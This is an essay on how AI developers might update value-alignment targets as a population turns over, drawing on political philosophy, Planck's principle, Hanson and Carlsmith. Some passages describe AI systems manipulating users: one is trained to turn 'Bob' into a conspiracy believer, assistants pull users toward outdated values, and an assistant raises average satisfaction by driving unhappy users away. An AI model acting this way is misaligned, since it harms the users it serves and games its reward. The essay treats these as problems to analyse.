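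Ferrara would go further and put some core commitments beyond the reach of any generation. According to Azmanova (2024), he thinks populism gains strength when people mistake the current electorate for the whole people. Galeotti, in a commentary on his book, replies that democracies can prevent a tyranny of the majority without assuming that the people spans generations. This seems right, since a list of basic rights can protect the minority whoever wrote it. But *Constitutions and Future Generations* explains that permanent protections secure later people's rights while restricting their freedom to make their own rules. If the people who write the list leave out something important, or include a prejudice of their own, their successors may struggle to correct it.

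### Promises to people now dead

A woman leaves her land to a town on condition that it remains a park. Thirty years after her death, most residents want to build houses there. If the dead have no say, the town seems free to build. But then nobody could rely on a promise meant to outlast them, and she might never have given the land.

The promise to her binds the town because the town made it. Keeping it doesn't give her a vote, which she would have if the town counted her love of parks every time it measured its residents' values. On Pettit's account, a group agent can make a pledge that rules out a change of mind as an excuse for breaking it. Newcomers inherit the pledge along with the park. Under Madison's test, they would still be free of it if the burden of keeping it came to far outweigh the value of the gift.

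An AI company could make similar promises. If it told users that it would never train on their conversations, even after their deaths, later users' approval would not release it from that promise. But most of what a developer knows about past values does not come from promises. Answering a survey in 2026 did not give people a right to have chatbots share their opinions in 2060. The claims of the dead can be a reason to keep particular promises to them, but not to keep a fixed roster.

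### People who are not yet members

People who are not yet born have no standing under this argument. The living could vote unanimously to build an AI system that would apply their values for centuries, and no member would be left to object. People born later would have to live with the system, and by the time they became members, it might be too late to change it.

Pellegrino proposes giving each generation full power over its constitution as long as it respects the freedom of later ones. The living reject rule by their predecessors because they are the current members, and their successors will be able to say the same. The living can respect that claim without guessing how future people would vote. Despite his objections to Jefferson's principle, Madison said he would be glad to see it announced in the United States, as a curb on unjust burdens on later generations.

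It is less clear what respecting their freedom involves, because almost every lasting decision takes away some options, as when a dam permanently floods a valley. Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, distinguishes jurisdictional sovereignty, roughly being entitled to make the rules, from effective sovereignty, having real choices when making them. Later generations might be legally free to replace an AI system but depend on it so heavily that they could not do so in practice. Pellegrino's condition therefore seems to require leaving them a practical way to change the target as well as a legal right to change it.

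### The right to decide and the right answer

Suppose another 20 years of turnover brought support in the 100-person population back down from 70 to 50 percent. If members have equal standing, the AI system's target would have to move back too. If nothing else had changed, the two shifts could not both be improvements, but both would have the members' authority. The argument from equal standing therefore addresses who decides, but does not show that their values are right.

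In a democracy, people who lose an election accept that the winners may govern, but they do not have to conclude that the winners were right. A developer can treat newcomers' values the same way. An AI system might help with a practice because most members now accept it, and still tell a user who asks that people disagree about whether the practice is right. Newcomers' equal standing would not justify having the system call their view wiser than the one it replaced.

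## Whether a change of generations shows that anything was learned

Some developers may want an AI system to follow something more demanding than current opinion, such as what is right, or what people would endorse if they knew more and thought it over. Such a developer needs to know whether a shift from one generation to the next is any evidence that the newer view is better, because giving newcomers an equal say does not settle what the target should be.

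### The argument from evidence

When people change their minds because of reasons they have heard, the change is some evidence for the new view, because they knew the old view well and gave it up after finding something that counted against it. When a view spreads only because its opponents have died, no one has rejected the old view in this way. On this argument, generational replacement alone should not change an AI system's target if that target is defined as what is right, or as what people would endorse on reflection.

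A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose that anyone who reconsiders a moral question ends up with the better view 60 percent of the time. Each person who reconsiders a practice and ends up in favour then multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each who ends up against it divides them by 1.5:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 1.5^(a − b)

Here a is the number of people who reconsidered and ended up in favour, and b is the number who reconsidered and ended up against.

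In the population of 100 where 20 opponents became supporters, a is 20. If nobody else changed their mind, b is 0 and the odds rise about 3,300-fold. In the population with turnover, a and b are both 0, so the odds don't change, although support also rises to 70 percent. If 6 of the supporters who stayed turn against the practice, the odds fall by a factor of about 11, although turnover still raises support to 64 percent.

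The figure of 3,300 is not credible, because the formula treats the 20 judgements as independent. If all 20 people heard the same sermon, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. Surveys also don't identify people who think hard about a question and keep the same view. If the 30 remaining opponents had all done so, b would be 30 and the evidence would favour the opposite conclusion.

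People also change their minds because of influences such as advertising or pressure from friends, which have nothing to do with whether a view is right. A change of mind of that kind is no better evidence of learning than the deaths of people who held the old view. So the argument depends on whether people responded to reasons, and a change of mind is only a rough sign that they did. Defenders of generational change can reply that the replacement of one generation by another is sometimes a sign of this too.

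### What a new cohort may know

A cohort's formative experience can give it evidence that its elders lacked. Someone who grew up with openly gay classmates knows first-hand about gay people's lives, which a person born in 1920 may have heard about only in sermons and newspapers. The younger person never changed her mind, because she had this evidence before she formed a view. The formula gives her no weight, which seems wrong.

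An experience is evidence only if it bears on the question. Inglehart's postwar cohorts cared less about rising prices because they had never gone without necessities. This explains their priorities but doesn't show that their parents were mistaken about prices. A shift that happens only because some groups have larger families doesn't reflect any new experience.

Turnover also removes evidence. People who have lived under a dictatorship know things about it that their grandchildren can only read about. If support for strong leaders rises as the last of those people die, the newcomers lack evidence that the earlier generation had.

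One way to check is to see whether the same experience also changes older people's views. If a man of 70 who learns that his grandson is gay tends to change his views as young people did, the experience is probably working as evidence. If it affects only people under 20, the change is more like picking up an accent. Many adults did change their minds about same-sex marriage, which fits the idea that the experience worked as evidence, although social pressure could also have moved old and young together.

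### The elders' values have causes too

The older generation got its values from parents, schools and circumstances, just as the younger one did. Most of the original 100 people may never have reconsidered the practice either. If upbringing makes the newcomers' views suspect, their predecessors' views are equally suspect, and the developer has no reason to treat 50 percent as the correct starting point.

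This reply weakens the case for keeping the old target, but it does not support moving to 70 percent. It is a reason to be less confident in both figures.

Someone who wants to treat the generations alike could count every sincere view as a small piece of evidence, even after its holder dies. Of the 140 people who were ever in the population, 38 stayers, 12 leavers and 32 joiners supported the practice, a total of 82, or 59 percent. Counted this way, support rises from 50 to 59 percent when the joiners arrive, whereas support among current members rises to 70 percent. The current figure is higher because it drops the leavers, most of whom were opponents, though their deaths are no evidence that they were wrong.

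### Planck's principle

Older people may also fail to respond to good reasons. If so, even a sound, widely known argument could change the average only as the people who ignored it die and are replaced.

The demographer Norman Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, called the constant replacement of a society's members *demographic metabolism*. He thought that each new cohort might threaten stability but also gave society an opportunity to transform itself, though not necessarily for the better. As Lutz (2012) recounts in *Demographic Metabolism*, Ryder reasoned that new people make up for individuals' limited flexibility, so "the society whose members were immortal would resemble a stagnant pond". Lutz doubts that such a society would stagnate, because people who kept learning all their lives could still change it.

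The evidence that older people ignore reasons is weaker than the stereotype suggests. Adults tend to return to settled dispositions, but over a few years they may not have heard any new reasons to change. The sociologist Nicholas Danigelis (2007) found that attitudes change within cohorts, most often towards greater tolerance. Some of that change may come from less tolerant people dying earlier.

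The best-known version of the claim comes from the physicist Max Planck, who said that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a generation grows up that is used to it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the idea in the life sciences. They started with 12,935 elite researchers and picked out 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They took the papers each researcher's laboratory had published in the five years before the researcher died and used an algorithm to find the most similar papers in the medical literature. They counted each resulting group of papers as a subfield.

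This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive, matched on factors such as the star's age and the number of citations to the original paper. They needed the comparison because subfields grow and decline even when no star dies. Suppose that people who never worked with the star publish 10 papers a year in each of two subfields. Some years later they publish 8 in the subfield whose star is alive and 8.7 in the one whose star has died. Output has fallen in both, but in the second it is about 9 percent higher than it would have been without the death.

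The actual effect was close to this. Relative to the comparison subfields, the number of papers by people who had never collaborated with the star rose 8.6 percent after the death, while the number by former collaborators fell 20.7 percent. Non-collaborators published about 38 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent for citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the star's work, and the new leaders tended to come from other fields.

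These numbers fit Planck's view, but they do not show that the stars had failed to respond to good reasons. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. They think outsiders had stayed away out of reluctance to challenge a leading figure. The stars do not seem to have kept rivals out by controlling grants, and fewer than 1 percent of them were on the panels that review National Institutes of Health applications. In some subfields, however, surviving collaborators who held such positions could still limit who entered.

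Something similar could happen with moral views. In a village where everyone respects a priest who condemns contraception, people who disagree with him may keep quiet until he dies. A survey the following year would show a sudden rise in support for contraception, although only one person had died and the villagers who disagreed with him had been persuaded years before.

The comparison with science is limited. These researchers died while still running laboratories, whereas most members of a generation die in old age, after much of their influence has faded. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to sciences that are structured differently, such as pure mathematics or high-energy physics.

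It is also harder to tell whether a new moral view is better than an old one. Citations come from later scientists, so a high count partly shows that a field's current members like its current direction. If that were enough to show progress, the newcomers in the 100-person example could prove themselves right by agreeing with one another. Biologists have other checks, since a drug based on a false theory will often fail in patients, but we have no check as clear for views about marriage or punishment.

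The reply therefore shows that good arguments *can* change a population's values through generational replacement, particularly when young people hear both sides before making up their minds. But their youth may make them just as open to bad arguments.

### Hanson on drift

The economist Robin Hanson considers arguments of either kind a relatively weak source of changes in values, according to the game designer Frank Lantz's paraphrase of a series of conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In Hanson's view, people's attitudes change as the world does, and most people just go along. The cultures that last, grow and get copied spread their values.

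Hanson's main example is farming. Foragers who became farmers came to value hierarchy and obedience, because farming societies needed those values. As people have grown rich over the past few centuries, the pressure to hold them has eased, and people have partly gone back to foragers' tastes for democracy, travel, art and sexual freedom. If he is right, much of what people call moral progress is a side effect of wealth, and a long enough depression might undo it.

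In The Jim Rutt Show's interview *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, Hanson described two ways in which cultural change can be adaptive, meaning that it helps a culture survive and spread. People may be following a programme that evolution built into them long ago, such as behaving differently in crowds. Or better-adapted cultures may be displacing others through selection. He calls every other change *drift*, because there is no particular reason to expect it to be adaptive.

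Hanson thinks selection used to limit drift. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures living close to subsistence. One that made too many mistakes would lose out to its neighbours through famine, disease or invasion. Today there are only a few very large cultures, and they are rich and seldom fight wars that could destroy them. Their values change faster than before, with much less to correct them. He is not confident that any one change is bad, but he guesses that a thousand of them together are.

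Hanson compares this with business, where most innovation comes from better companies replacing worse ones, and companies seldom manage to reform themselves. A failed company's culture may disappear with it, but when old people die, their successors usually grow up in the same culture and take its mistakes further. So in Hanson's account, generational turnover brings new values but doesn't correct the culture's mistakes.

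However, values can be adaptive without being right. A society that enslaved its neighbours might have outgrown one that refused to. If selection had preserved slavery, the values of Hanson's peasant cultures would have been well corrected by his standard, even though most people would consider them badly wrong. His account gives good reason to doubt that the newest values are the best, but no reason to think that harsher competition produced better ones.

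### Carlsmith's answer

Hanson uses the history of values to criticise people who worry about AI. Human values have changed enormously, mostly without much reflection, and would keep changing without AI. He argues that if we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force later people to be more Greek, perhaps we should not try so hard to control the values of our successors, whether human or machine.

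The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers that our being glad proves nothing. Almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not create someone with different values instead. If we carelessly filled the future with beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. A better test is whether the *Greeks* would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make us more like themselves.

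On a traditional view, Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone could explain why to him. If he had prevented later people from abolishing it, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. Even a developer whose AI follows a fixed roster of people could accept this kind of change, provided the AI followed what those people would endorse if they understood more.

But Hanson denies that reason drove much of the change from the Greeks' values to ours. Carlsmith objects that, on this view, if the Greeks would have been horrified by our values even after full reflection, and we should copy their restraint, then we should expect to be just as horrified by our descendants' values after full reflection. It is hard to see why such a future would be good. Carlsmith suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. He still shares some of Hanson's discomfort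 about controlling future people's values, and he says we can steer away from a worthless future without fixing today's particular opinions in place.

Hanson (September 2025) makes a related argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he reconstructs their case, knowing how training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want later. Few of the things it might want include human happiness, so a powerful AI will probably kill us and create little of value. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. By that reasoning, he argues, today's people would have to prevent their far more numerous and changed successors from existing.

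Some people told Hanson that AI would change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He replied that human culture also changes values quickly and makes people very pliable. His comparison needs more support than this. Carlsmith had already objected, in response to Hanson's earlier writing, that Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems have values like ours from the fact that they fit into the human economy.

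Whatever it shows about AI, the review is right that we cannot conclude that successors are wrong merely because their values are different and hard to predict. But we also cannot conclude that they are right because they came later.

### Telling progress from drift

If separate societies reach the same view independently, they may all have noticed something true. If five isolated societies were each equally likely to drift either way on a question, there would be a one in 16 chance that all five would move in the same direction. Agreement is much less surprising among societies that watch the same films and send their students to the same universities. Hanson thinks that elites around the world now share one dominant culture, which would make recent agreement between countries weak evidence.

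Societies can also converge because they face the same conditions. The six European countries in Inglehart's surveys all became more postmaterialist, and all had grown richer. Farming societies may likewise each have come to value obedience on their own without discovering that obedience is good. Convergence is the strongest evidence of learning when the societies differ in wealth, religion and form of government.

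Another sign of progress is that the newer view holds up under argument. A developer could bring supporters and opponents of a practice together, have each side hear the best case against its view, and see who changes their mind. If opponents often do and supporters seldom do, the newer view has passed a test that it would be unlikely to pass if it had spread through drift. But people may give in to a better speaker or to the larger group. The test also leaves out people who have died. The 100-person example still has 30 opponents who can argue their side, but once everyone who held a view has died, its critics may only ever hear a weak version of it.

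Carlsmith's question about Aristotle suggests a third test, which is whether earlier people would have accepted the change if they had been informed. The answer for people long dead is a guess, since no one can ask them. In one conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that most people of the past would endorse most modern values on reflection, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson replies that they might never accept some changes, such as the neglect of their gods, less respect for elders and family lineage, and putting romance ahead of duty to family. Mowshowitz suggests that many ancients worshipped Apollo for practical reasons and would stop once they saw it was pointless. Hanson doubts that people thought about marriage, children or death in such a practical way.

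The test is more practical over a few decades because some of the earlier people are still alive. In the 100-person example, 22 opponents stayed throughout. A developer could tell them what the joiners know and see how many change their minds. For the test to be fair, the developer would also have to tell the supporters what the opponents know.

Suppose that half of the 22 opponents come round and none of the supporters do. If the other opponents would respond in the same way, the figures look like this:

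| Support for the practice | Original 100 people | Current 100 people | All 140 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views as people held them | 50% | 70% | 59% |
| Views if half the opponents came round | 75% | 85% | 79% |

The most interesting figure, 75 percent for the original population, suggests that the earlier members would largely have accepted the shift towards support. That figure may be too high, because 70 percent of the leavers were opponents, compared with 37 percent of the stayers, and people from a more strongly opposed group may be harder to persuade. If none of the 22 had changed their minds, the developer would have no sign that the joiners knew anything the earlier members didn't.

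### What makes a value correct

Which of these figures matters depends on what makes a value correct. If a value is correct because most members want it, the 70 percent figure matters, whether or not anyone has learned anything. On this view, drift cannot be a mistake, because the majority has nothing to be mistaken about. The argument from evidence also fails on this view, since it assumes that opinions are evidence of something beyond themselves.

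If a correct value is one that people would endorse on reflection, the 70 percent figure is only a starting point. New members may bring information that would change everyone's considered view, and they also change whose considered views count. In the table, reflection narrows the gap between the original and current populations from 20 points to 10. A target based on people's extrapolated volition would therefore still depend on who is in the population, unless everyone would agree after reflecting for long enough.

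Some philosophers think that moral truths do not depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, slavery was wrong even in societies where nobody objected to it. Likewise, the practice in the example is either acceptable or not, and turnover cannot change which. The percentages in the table are at most evidence about whether it is acceptable, and this favours counting all 140 people, living or dead.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether moral views have any connection with moral truth. Carlsmith observes that if careful reflection would reveal the truth, values that horrify us even after such reflection really are horrifying. A developer who believes that careful reflection reveals the truth should give most weight to the people who have thought hardest, whichever generation they belong to. If Hanson is right that wealth and competition shape values and reason has little influence,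 neither generation's views are good evidence. A developer who wants the true answer would then have to examine the arguments for and against the practice.

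## Rules for updating the target as people come and go

A developer who has chosen a constituency still needs a rule for setting the target as its membership changes. In the 100-person population, 40 people leave over 20 years and 40 others arrive, which raises support for the practice from 50 to 70 percent although nobody changes their mind. Five simple rules give five different results for this population.

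| Rule | Whom the developer counts after 20 years | Support for the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roster | The original 100, with leavers at their last known views | 50% |
| Stayers only | The 60 people present throughout | 63%, the same as at the start |
| Everyone who was ever a member | All 140 people equally | 59% |
| Rolling roster | The current 100 | 70% |
| Running average | Current members, but the target closes only a fifth of the gap each year | About 65% |

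The last figure assumes that support rises by one point a year.

Suppose the AI system may help with the practice only if the target shows at least two-thirds support. Only the rolling roster would then allow the system to help. With a simple majority threshold, every rule except the fixed roster would allow it, and a developer who counted only the stayers would have allowed it from the start.

### Original members and former members

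With a fixed roster, nobody can change the target by changing who belongs to the population, so the mining company would have gained nothing by moving 30 workers into the village. The target can still change when people on the roster change their minds, but fewer of them can affect it as time passes, because those who leave are counted by the views they held when they left. In the example, 28 of the people who left opposed the practice, and they will count as opponents for as long as the developer uses the roster. Once 34 of the original 100 have left as opponents, support can no longer reach two-thirds.

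This rule assumes that people who belonged on the chosen date have an authority that later members lack. That assumption is hard to defend for a system that stays in use for decades. It matters much less for one that the developer will replace in four years, because only about 7 percent of adults will have turned over by then. Even if everyone who left had opposed the practice and everyone who joined supported it, support would differ by only about 7 points between the fixed and rolling rosters.

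Counting only the stayers suits a developer who accepts the argument from evidence, which says that people who change their minds may have learned something, but that replacement alone does not show learning. The method works well as a measurement, because the result moves only if the stayers change their minds, but it makes a poor target. The developer cannot know at the start who will stay, and so can calculate the starting figure of 63 percent only in hindsight. The 40 newcomers never count, and after 60 years the target would depend on a few very old people.

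A developer could instead keep the original target of 50 percent and adjust it only when people change their minds. If 6 of the 38 supporters who stayed had turned against the practice, the target would fall to 44 percent while support among current members rose to 64 percent, so the system would move away from the views of the people it serves.

Counting everyone who was ever a member suits someone who treats every sincere view, even a dead person's, as evidence about what is right. It keeps a record of views that turnover would otherwise erase, but the target moves more slowly as the list of former members grows. If 40 more people replaced 40 others every 20 years, and 32 of each new group supported the practice, support would take more than 60 years to reach two-thirds, compared with 17 years with a rolling roster.

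The result also depends on how far back the records go. If the developer found an older list of 40 former members, only 10 of whom had supported the practice, support would drop from 59 to 51 percent, even though no one had changed their views, joined or left.

### Current members

A rolling roster gives newcomers the same say as everyone else from the day they arrive, so it suits a developer who accepts the argument from equal standing. It is also the easiest rule to explain to the people it covers.

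The drawback is that the target follows every swing in opinion. A system with a rolling roster would have followed Tormos's European cohorts towards postmaterialism in the 1980s and part of the way back in the 1990s. Small changes in support around a threshold could also make the system switch back and forth. If support were 66 percent one year, 67 the next and then 66 again, the system would refuse to help with the practice, start helping and then refuse again. A developer could prevent this by setting a lower threshold, such as 60 percent, for stopping help than for starting it.

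Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a similar choice between old and current values for a single person. They imagine an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them, but if he saw one, he would become a believer and want more. If the developer trains the system to satisfy whatever Bob wants at each moment, the system loses 100 points for showing him the first conspiracy theory but gains 100 for each later one. The training therefore rewards the system for turning Bob into a believer.

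Training the system on Bob's initial wishes avoids this if he starts out uninterested. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. Some encouraged unwanted influence, and others made the system so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations.

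Bob's initial wishes are like a fixed roster, and his current wishes are like a rolling one. The comparison is limited because nobody replaces Bob, but it shows that a developer cannot assume the oldest or newest values are safe simply because of when people held them.

### A target that moves part of the way

A running average is a compromise between the old target and the current population. Each year the developer moves the target by a fixed fraction of the gap:

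next year's target = (1 − λ) × this year's target + λ × current members' average

The update rate, λ, is 0.2 in the example. Support starts at 50 percent and rises by one point a year. After one year the target is 1 point behind. The next year the developer closes a fifth of that gap, leaving 0.8, but support rises by another point, so the gap grows to 1.8. It then grows to 2.4 and 3.0, and levels off at 5, because a fifth of 5 is the one point that support gains each year. After 20 years support is 70 percent and the gap is 4.9 points, so the target is about 65 percent.

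If the average moves steadily by v points a year, the gap settles at v/λ, where λ is the update rate. Here v is 1 and λ is 0.2, so the gap settles at 5 points. It would settle at 2 points with an update rate of 0.5, and at 20 with a rate of 0.05.

The formulas for the running average and the lag come from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, which uses them to describe how an AI assistant keeps up with one user's changing values. The lag formula also gives a rough estimate of how the rule would work in a real country. If 2 percent of adults turn over each year and newcomers are 30 points more supportive than the people they replace, the average rises by 0.6 points a year and the target stays 3 points behind. American support for same-sex marriage rose faster, by about 1.8 points a year between 1996 and 2018.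 A target with the same update rate would have been about 9 points behind, at 58 percent when actual support was 67 percent.

A running average is useful because brief fluctuations hardly affect it. If a scandal raises support by 10 points for a single year, the target rises by only 2 points and then drifts back. Longer swings do affect the target, which closes more than 80 percent of a lasting gap within eight years. The rule also does not correct for sample turnover, so a developer still has to check who the raters are. If a new contractor's raters are 6 points more approving than the old ones, the target moves 4 points towards their views in five years and eventually moves the full 6.

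It is harder to say which view of newcomers would justify a running average. If all current members have equal standing, it is hard to see why former members should keep any influence. If only learning should move the target, a few years' delay doesn't show that anyone has learned anything. The best reason for delay is that a change might not last, but that concern applies mostly to people who have recently changed their minds. Vaisey and Kiley's panels suggest that most adults have settled views on most questions, so newcomers will probably still hold theirs in five years, yet a running average delays their influence anyway.

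### A simulation of users and their assistants

Tomašev and colleagues also tested what happens when AI systems pull people back towards their earlier values. They simulated 1,000 users, each with a personal AI assistant, for 10,000 steps. At each step, four things could change a user's values: chance, the values of the people they were connected to, what they learned from conditions around them, and the assistant's pull towards its model of their values. That model was a running average of the user's past values, so it was always somewhat out of date.

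Conditions in the simulation changed as well. Some values worked best under each set of conditions, and users were worse off the further their values were from these. Users also delegated tasks to their assistants, which acted on the outdated model. Users ended up worse off the harder the assistants pulled.

For a single user in steadily changing conditions, they proved that a stronger pull always makes the loss larger. Their formula for how far the user's values fall behind is:

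user's lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here v is how far the best values move at each step, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and w is how quickly the user learns from conditions. At the simulation's default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05, the assistant's pull doubles the user's lag from 20 steps' worth of change to 40.

The gap between the user and the assistant's model stays at only 10 steps however hard the assistant pulls. A developer who checked only whether assistants matched their users would therefore miss most of the problem. Users might miss it too. After a sudden, extreme change in conditions, simulated users whose assistants pulled hard stayed stuck with outdated values. They kept relying on their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them.

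Tomašev and colleagues suggest updating the assistant's model faster and weakening its influence when the user's values have fallen behind. The second remedy requires someone to know which values suit the new conditions. They admit that in practice a developer would have to rely on indirect signs.

The main result depends heavily on the assumption that values suited to current conditions are better. If a new dictatorship rewarded people for informing on their neighbours, someone who was slow to adapt would do badly in the model, although most of us would admire her. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes, such as the erosion of human rights protections, are harmful, and that attachment to earlier values might then protect people. They also assume that everyone has an assistant and that all users respond to theirs in the same way. So the simulation is a good reason to worry about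 AI systems that hold people back during changes they would benefit from, but it cannot show which changes those are.

It also has no births or deaths, and the same 1,000 users remain throughout. The researchers say their results are reasonable only for periods shorter than a generation. They discuss several extensions, including polarised groups, unusually influential users and assistants that learn from one another, but none in which people join or leave.

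Applying their work to turnover therefore goes beyond what they did. The lag formula carries over easily, since a running average depends only on how fast the population's average moves, whatever the cause. The welfare result does not carry over, because the assistant in the simulation pulls people back towards values they once held themselves. A newcomer never held the old values, so a system that pulled her towards them would be pulling her towards other people's views. This might leave her better or worse off, and the simulation does not help to decide which.

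### Past selves and past members

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks which values a person should act on when her values change. One of his examples is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and then quite suddenly came to care much more about physics. Friends invite her to join a band on the same day a university offers her a place to study physics.

Pettigrew treats a person as a kind of organisation made up of her past, present and future selves. He compares it to the University of Bristol, which has stayed the same university while its members have come and gone. The present self makes the decisions, but should make them on behalf of all the selves. She does this by taking a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome:

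value of an outcome = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U is the value that one self gives the outcome, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1.

Suppose Blandine's past selves value joining the band at 10 and studying physics at 3, while her present self values them at 2 and 8. If her past selves have 30 percent of the weight and her present self has the rest, physics wins by 6.5 to 4.4. If they have half the weight, the band wins by 6 to 5.5. (Her future selves would count too, but this example leaves them out.)

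A developer could do the same with a population. Giving equal weight to the members of 20 years ago and the current ones would put support for the practice at 60 percent. Support would reach two-thirds only if the current members had at least five-sixths of the weight. The running average is one version of this idea, giving less weight to populations further in the past.

Whether the idea carries over depends partly on whether it matters how a value ended. Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. He thinks Roshni may reasonably give some weight to that hope, and that Blandine may likewise give some weight to the values of her past selves, who gave up time with friends to practise music. An obvious objection is that the grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned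 hers. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values for as long as it existed.

This reply treats conversion as a form of replacement. If it is right, the population where 20 opponents changed their minds should have the same target as the one where 40 people were replaced. Weighting past and present equally gives 60 percent for both. A developer who accepts the argument from evidence would object that the change may reflect learning only where people changed their minds.

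In answering that objection, Pettigrew grants that if values were beliefs about what is really worthwhile, Blandine could ignore her past opinions, since her present ones should already reflect whatever she knew before. But Roshni cannot assume that her opinions reflect everything her grandmother knew. So a developer who thinks there is a truth about values has more reason to consult the records of dead members than a person has to consult her old diaries.

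Pettigrew himself assumes that values are not beliefs of this kind. He bases the weights on how closely the present self is connected to the person's other selves through memories and other mental states, shared values, and sacrifices. The first two connections help little with a population. A young adult does not have her great-grandfather's memories. Weighting past members by how far they share current members' values would give the least weight to those who disagreed, who are the only ones who could change the result much.

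The argument from sacrifice applies better to populations, because Pettigrew begins it with cases involving different people. He holds that someone who has justly benefited from another person's sacrifice should give that person's preferences some weight, and more if the sacrifice was greater. People who endured hardship to build a country's public hospitals may therefore have some claim on how later generations run them. But their sacrifice has little bearing on how much weight their views on marriage should get. Pettigrew also doesn't think that people create such a duty when they give something up to get something back. If a generation paid for an AI system so that later generations would follow its values, it would have made an investment, and later generations would owe it nothing for that.

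Another of Pettigrew's examples involves no sacrifice. Only one member of a group can make decisions at a time, perhaps because a kidnapper has arranged it, and the role passes from one member to the next. Each should consider the others when her turn comes. Generations also take turns being in charge, so the example seems to support giving weight to past and future members. It is more convincing for future members, because they will have to live with the results, as the kidnapper's other prisoners do. Pettigrew thinks we can also benefit the dead by bringing about what they consistently valued during their lives, but anyone who doubts this will see little reason to give them weight.

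Pettigrew's proposal gives a developer a reason to respect some of the projects that past members gave things up for, much as Madison thought debts could bind later generations that benefited from them. It is a weak basis for counting everything past members told a survey. It also lets current members set the weights, and when past members are other people, current members have an obvious interest in giving them little weight.

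### Changing some things slowly

A developer can use different rules for updating different parts of the target. Many countries can change ordinary laws by a simple majority but make their constitutions harder to amend. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. The constitution here is the model's written list of principles, as in constitutional AI. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while the public could regularly help revise the rest. Beltoft and colleagues leave open how to tell a routine revision from a fundamental one and what threshold a fundamental revision should meet.

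Suppose a developer follows the current majority on routine matters but removes a basic protection only after two votes, ten years apart, with at least two-thirds support in each. In the 100-person population, a majority supports the practice after one year, and two-thirds support it after 17. The system would adopt the practice after one year if it were addressing strangers by their first names. If it were reading other people's private messages, the system could help with it in year 27 at the earliest, and only if at least two-thirds still supported it then.

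This rule gives newcomers an equal vote on both kinds of question and makes it unlikely that a passing swing in opinion will remove a protection. It deals fairly well with a new majority that wants to ban a minority's religion. It suits a developer who accepts equal standing but thinks there are limits to what a majority may do, or who wants a fundamental change to survive years of argument first.

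It is difficult to decide what belongs on the protected list, because once something is listed, 34 of 100 members can keep it protected against the wishes of the other 66. If a developer in 1996 had listed the traditional definition of marriage as a basic commitment, Americans who wanted to change it would have lacked two-thirds support until about 2018 and would have had to wait until 2028 for the second vote. Jefferson's complaint about laws that stay in force until someone manages to repeal them applies here too.

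Making protections easier to add than to remove would help with omissions, but people often disagree about whether a change adds a protection or removes one. For example, some people think a ban on abortion protects a right, and others think it takes one away.

A developer might try to avoid the list by pulling the whole target gently towards a fixed document. Tomašev and colleagues model this. With an update rate of 0.2 and a pull of 0.1 towards the document, the target settles at two-thirds current opinion and one-third document. If the document sets support for the practice at 50 percent and current support stays at 70, the target settles at 63. The pull applies equally to manners and rights, and it protects rights poorly. If the document fully supported religious freedom but only 10 percent of current members did, the target would show 40 percent support. In the model, the pull also makes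 different communities' values more alike.

Another way to handle lasting disagreement is to record it in the constitution, as Beltoft and colleagues propose. They would mark a principle as *contested* if disagreement about it persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and divides identifiable groups. The constitution would then contain the main version and at least one minority version, with a note of who proposed each and why. A disagreement between generations could qualify. In the 100-person population, the constitution would record the views of the 70 supporters and the 30 opponents, and the system might explain both positions to users or refer difficult cases to a person.

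Newcomers could read the older view in its supporters' own words and later make it the main version again. But under this proposal, a contested principle becomes settled once the disagreement has dissolved. Turnover can end the disagreement without persuading anyone, since the last 30 opponents may die. Before marking the principle as settled, the people responsible for the constitution would need to check whether its opponents had changed their minds or were no longer there to object.

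## When the AI system affects who is in the population

A practice can lose its last opponents because they die or change their minds, but also because the AI system drives them away. A rolling roster is safe only if people join and leave for reasons mostly unrelated to the system, because otherwise the system can raise its score by changing whom the developer counts.

Suppose an assistant has 100 users, and its developer trains it to raise their average satisfaction. Seventy users rate it 80 out of 100 and 30 rate it 20, for a mean of 62. If 20 of the dissatisfied users quit, the mean among the remaining 80 is 72.5, although no one is better served. The assistant would have to raise all 30 dissatisfied users from 20 to 55 to get the same mean by giving better answers. Training on the average rewards both results equally, and driving 20 users away may be much easier than improving the answers.

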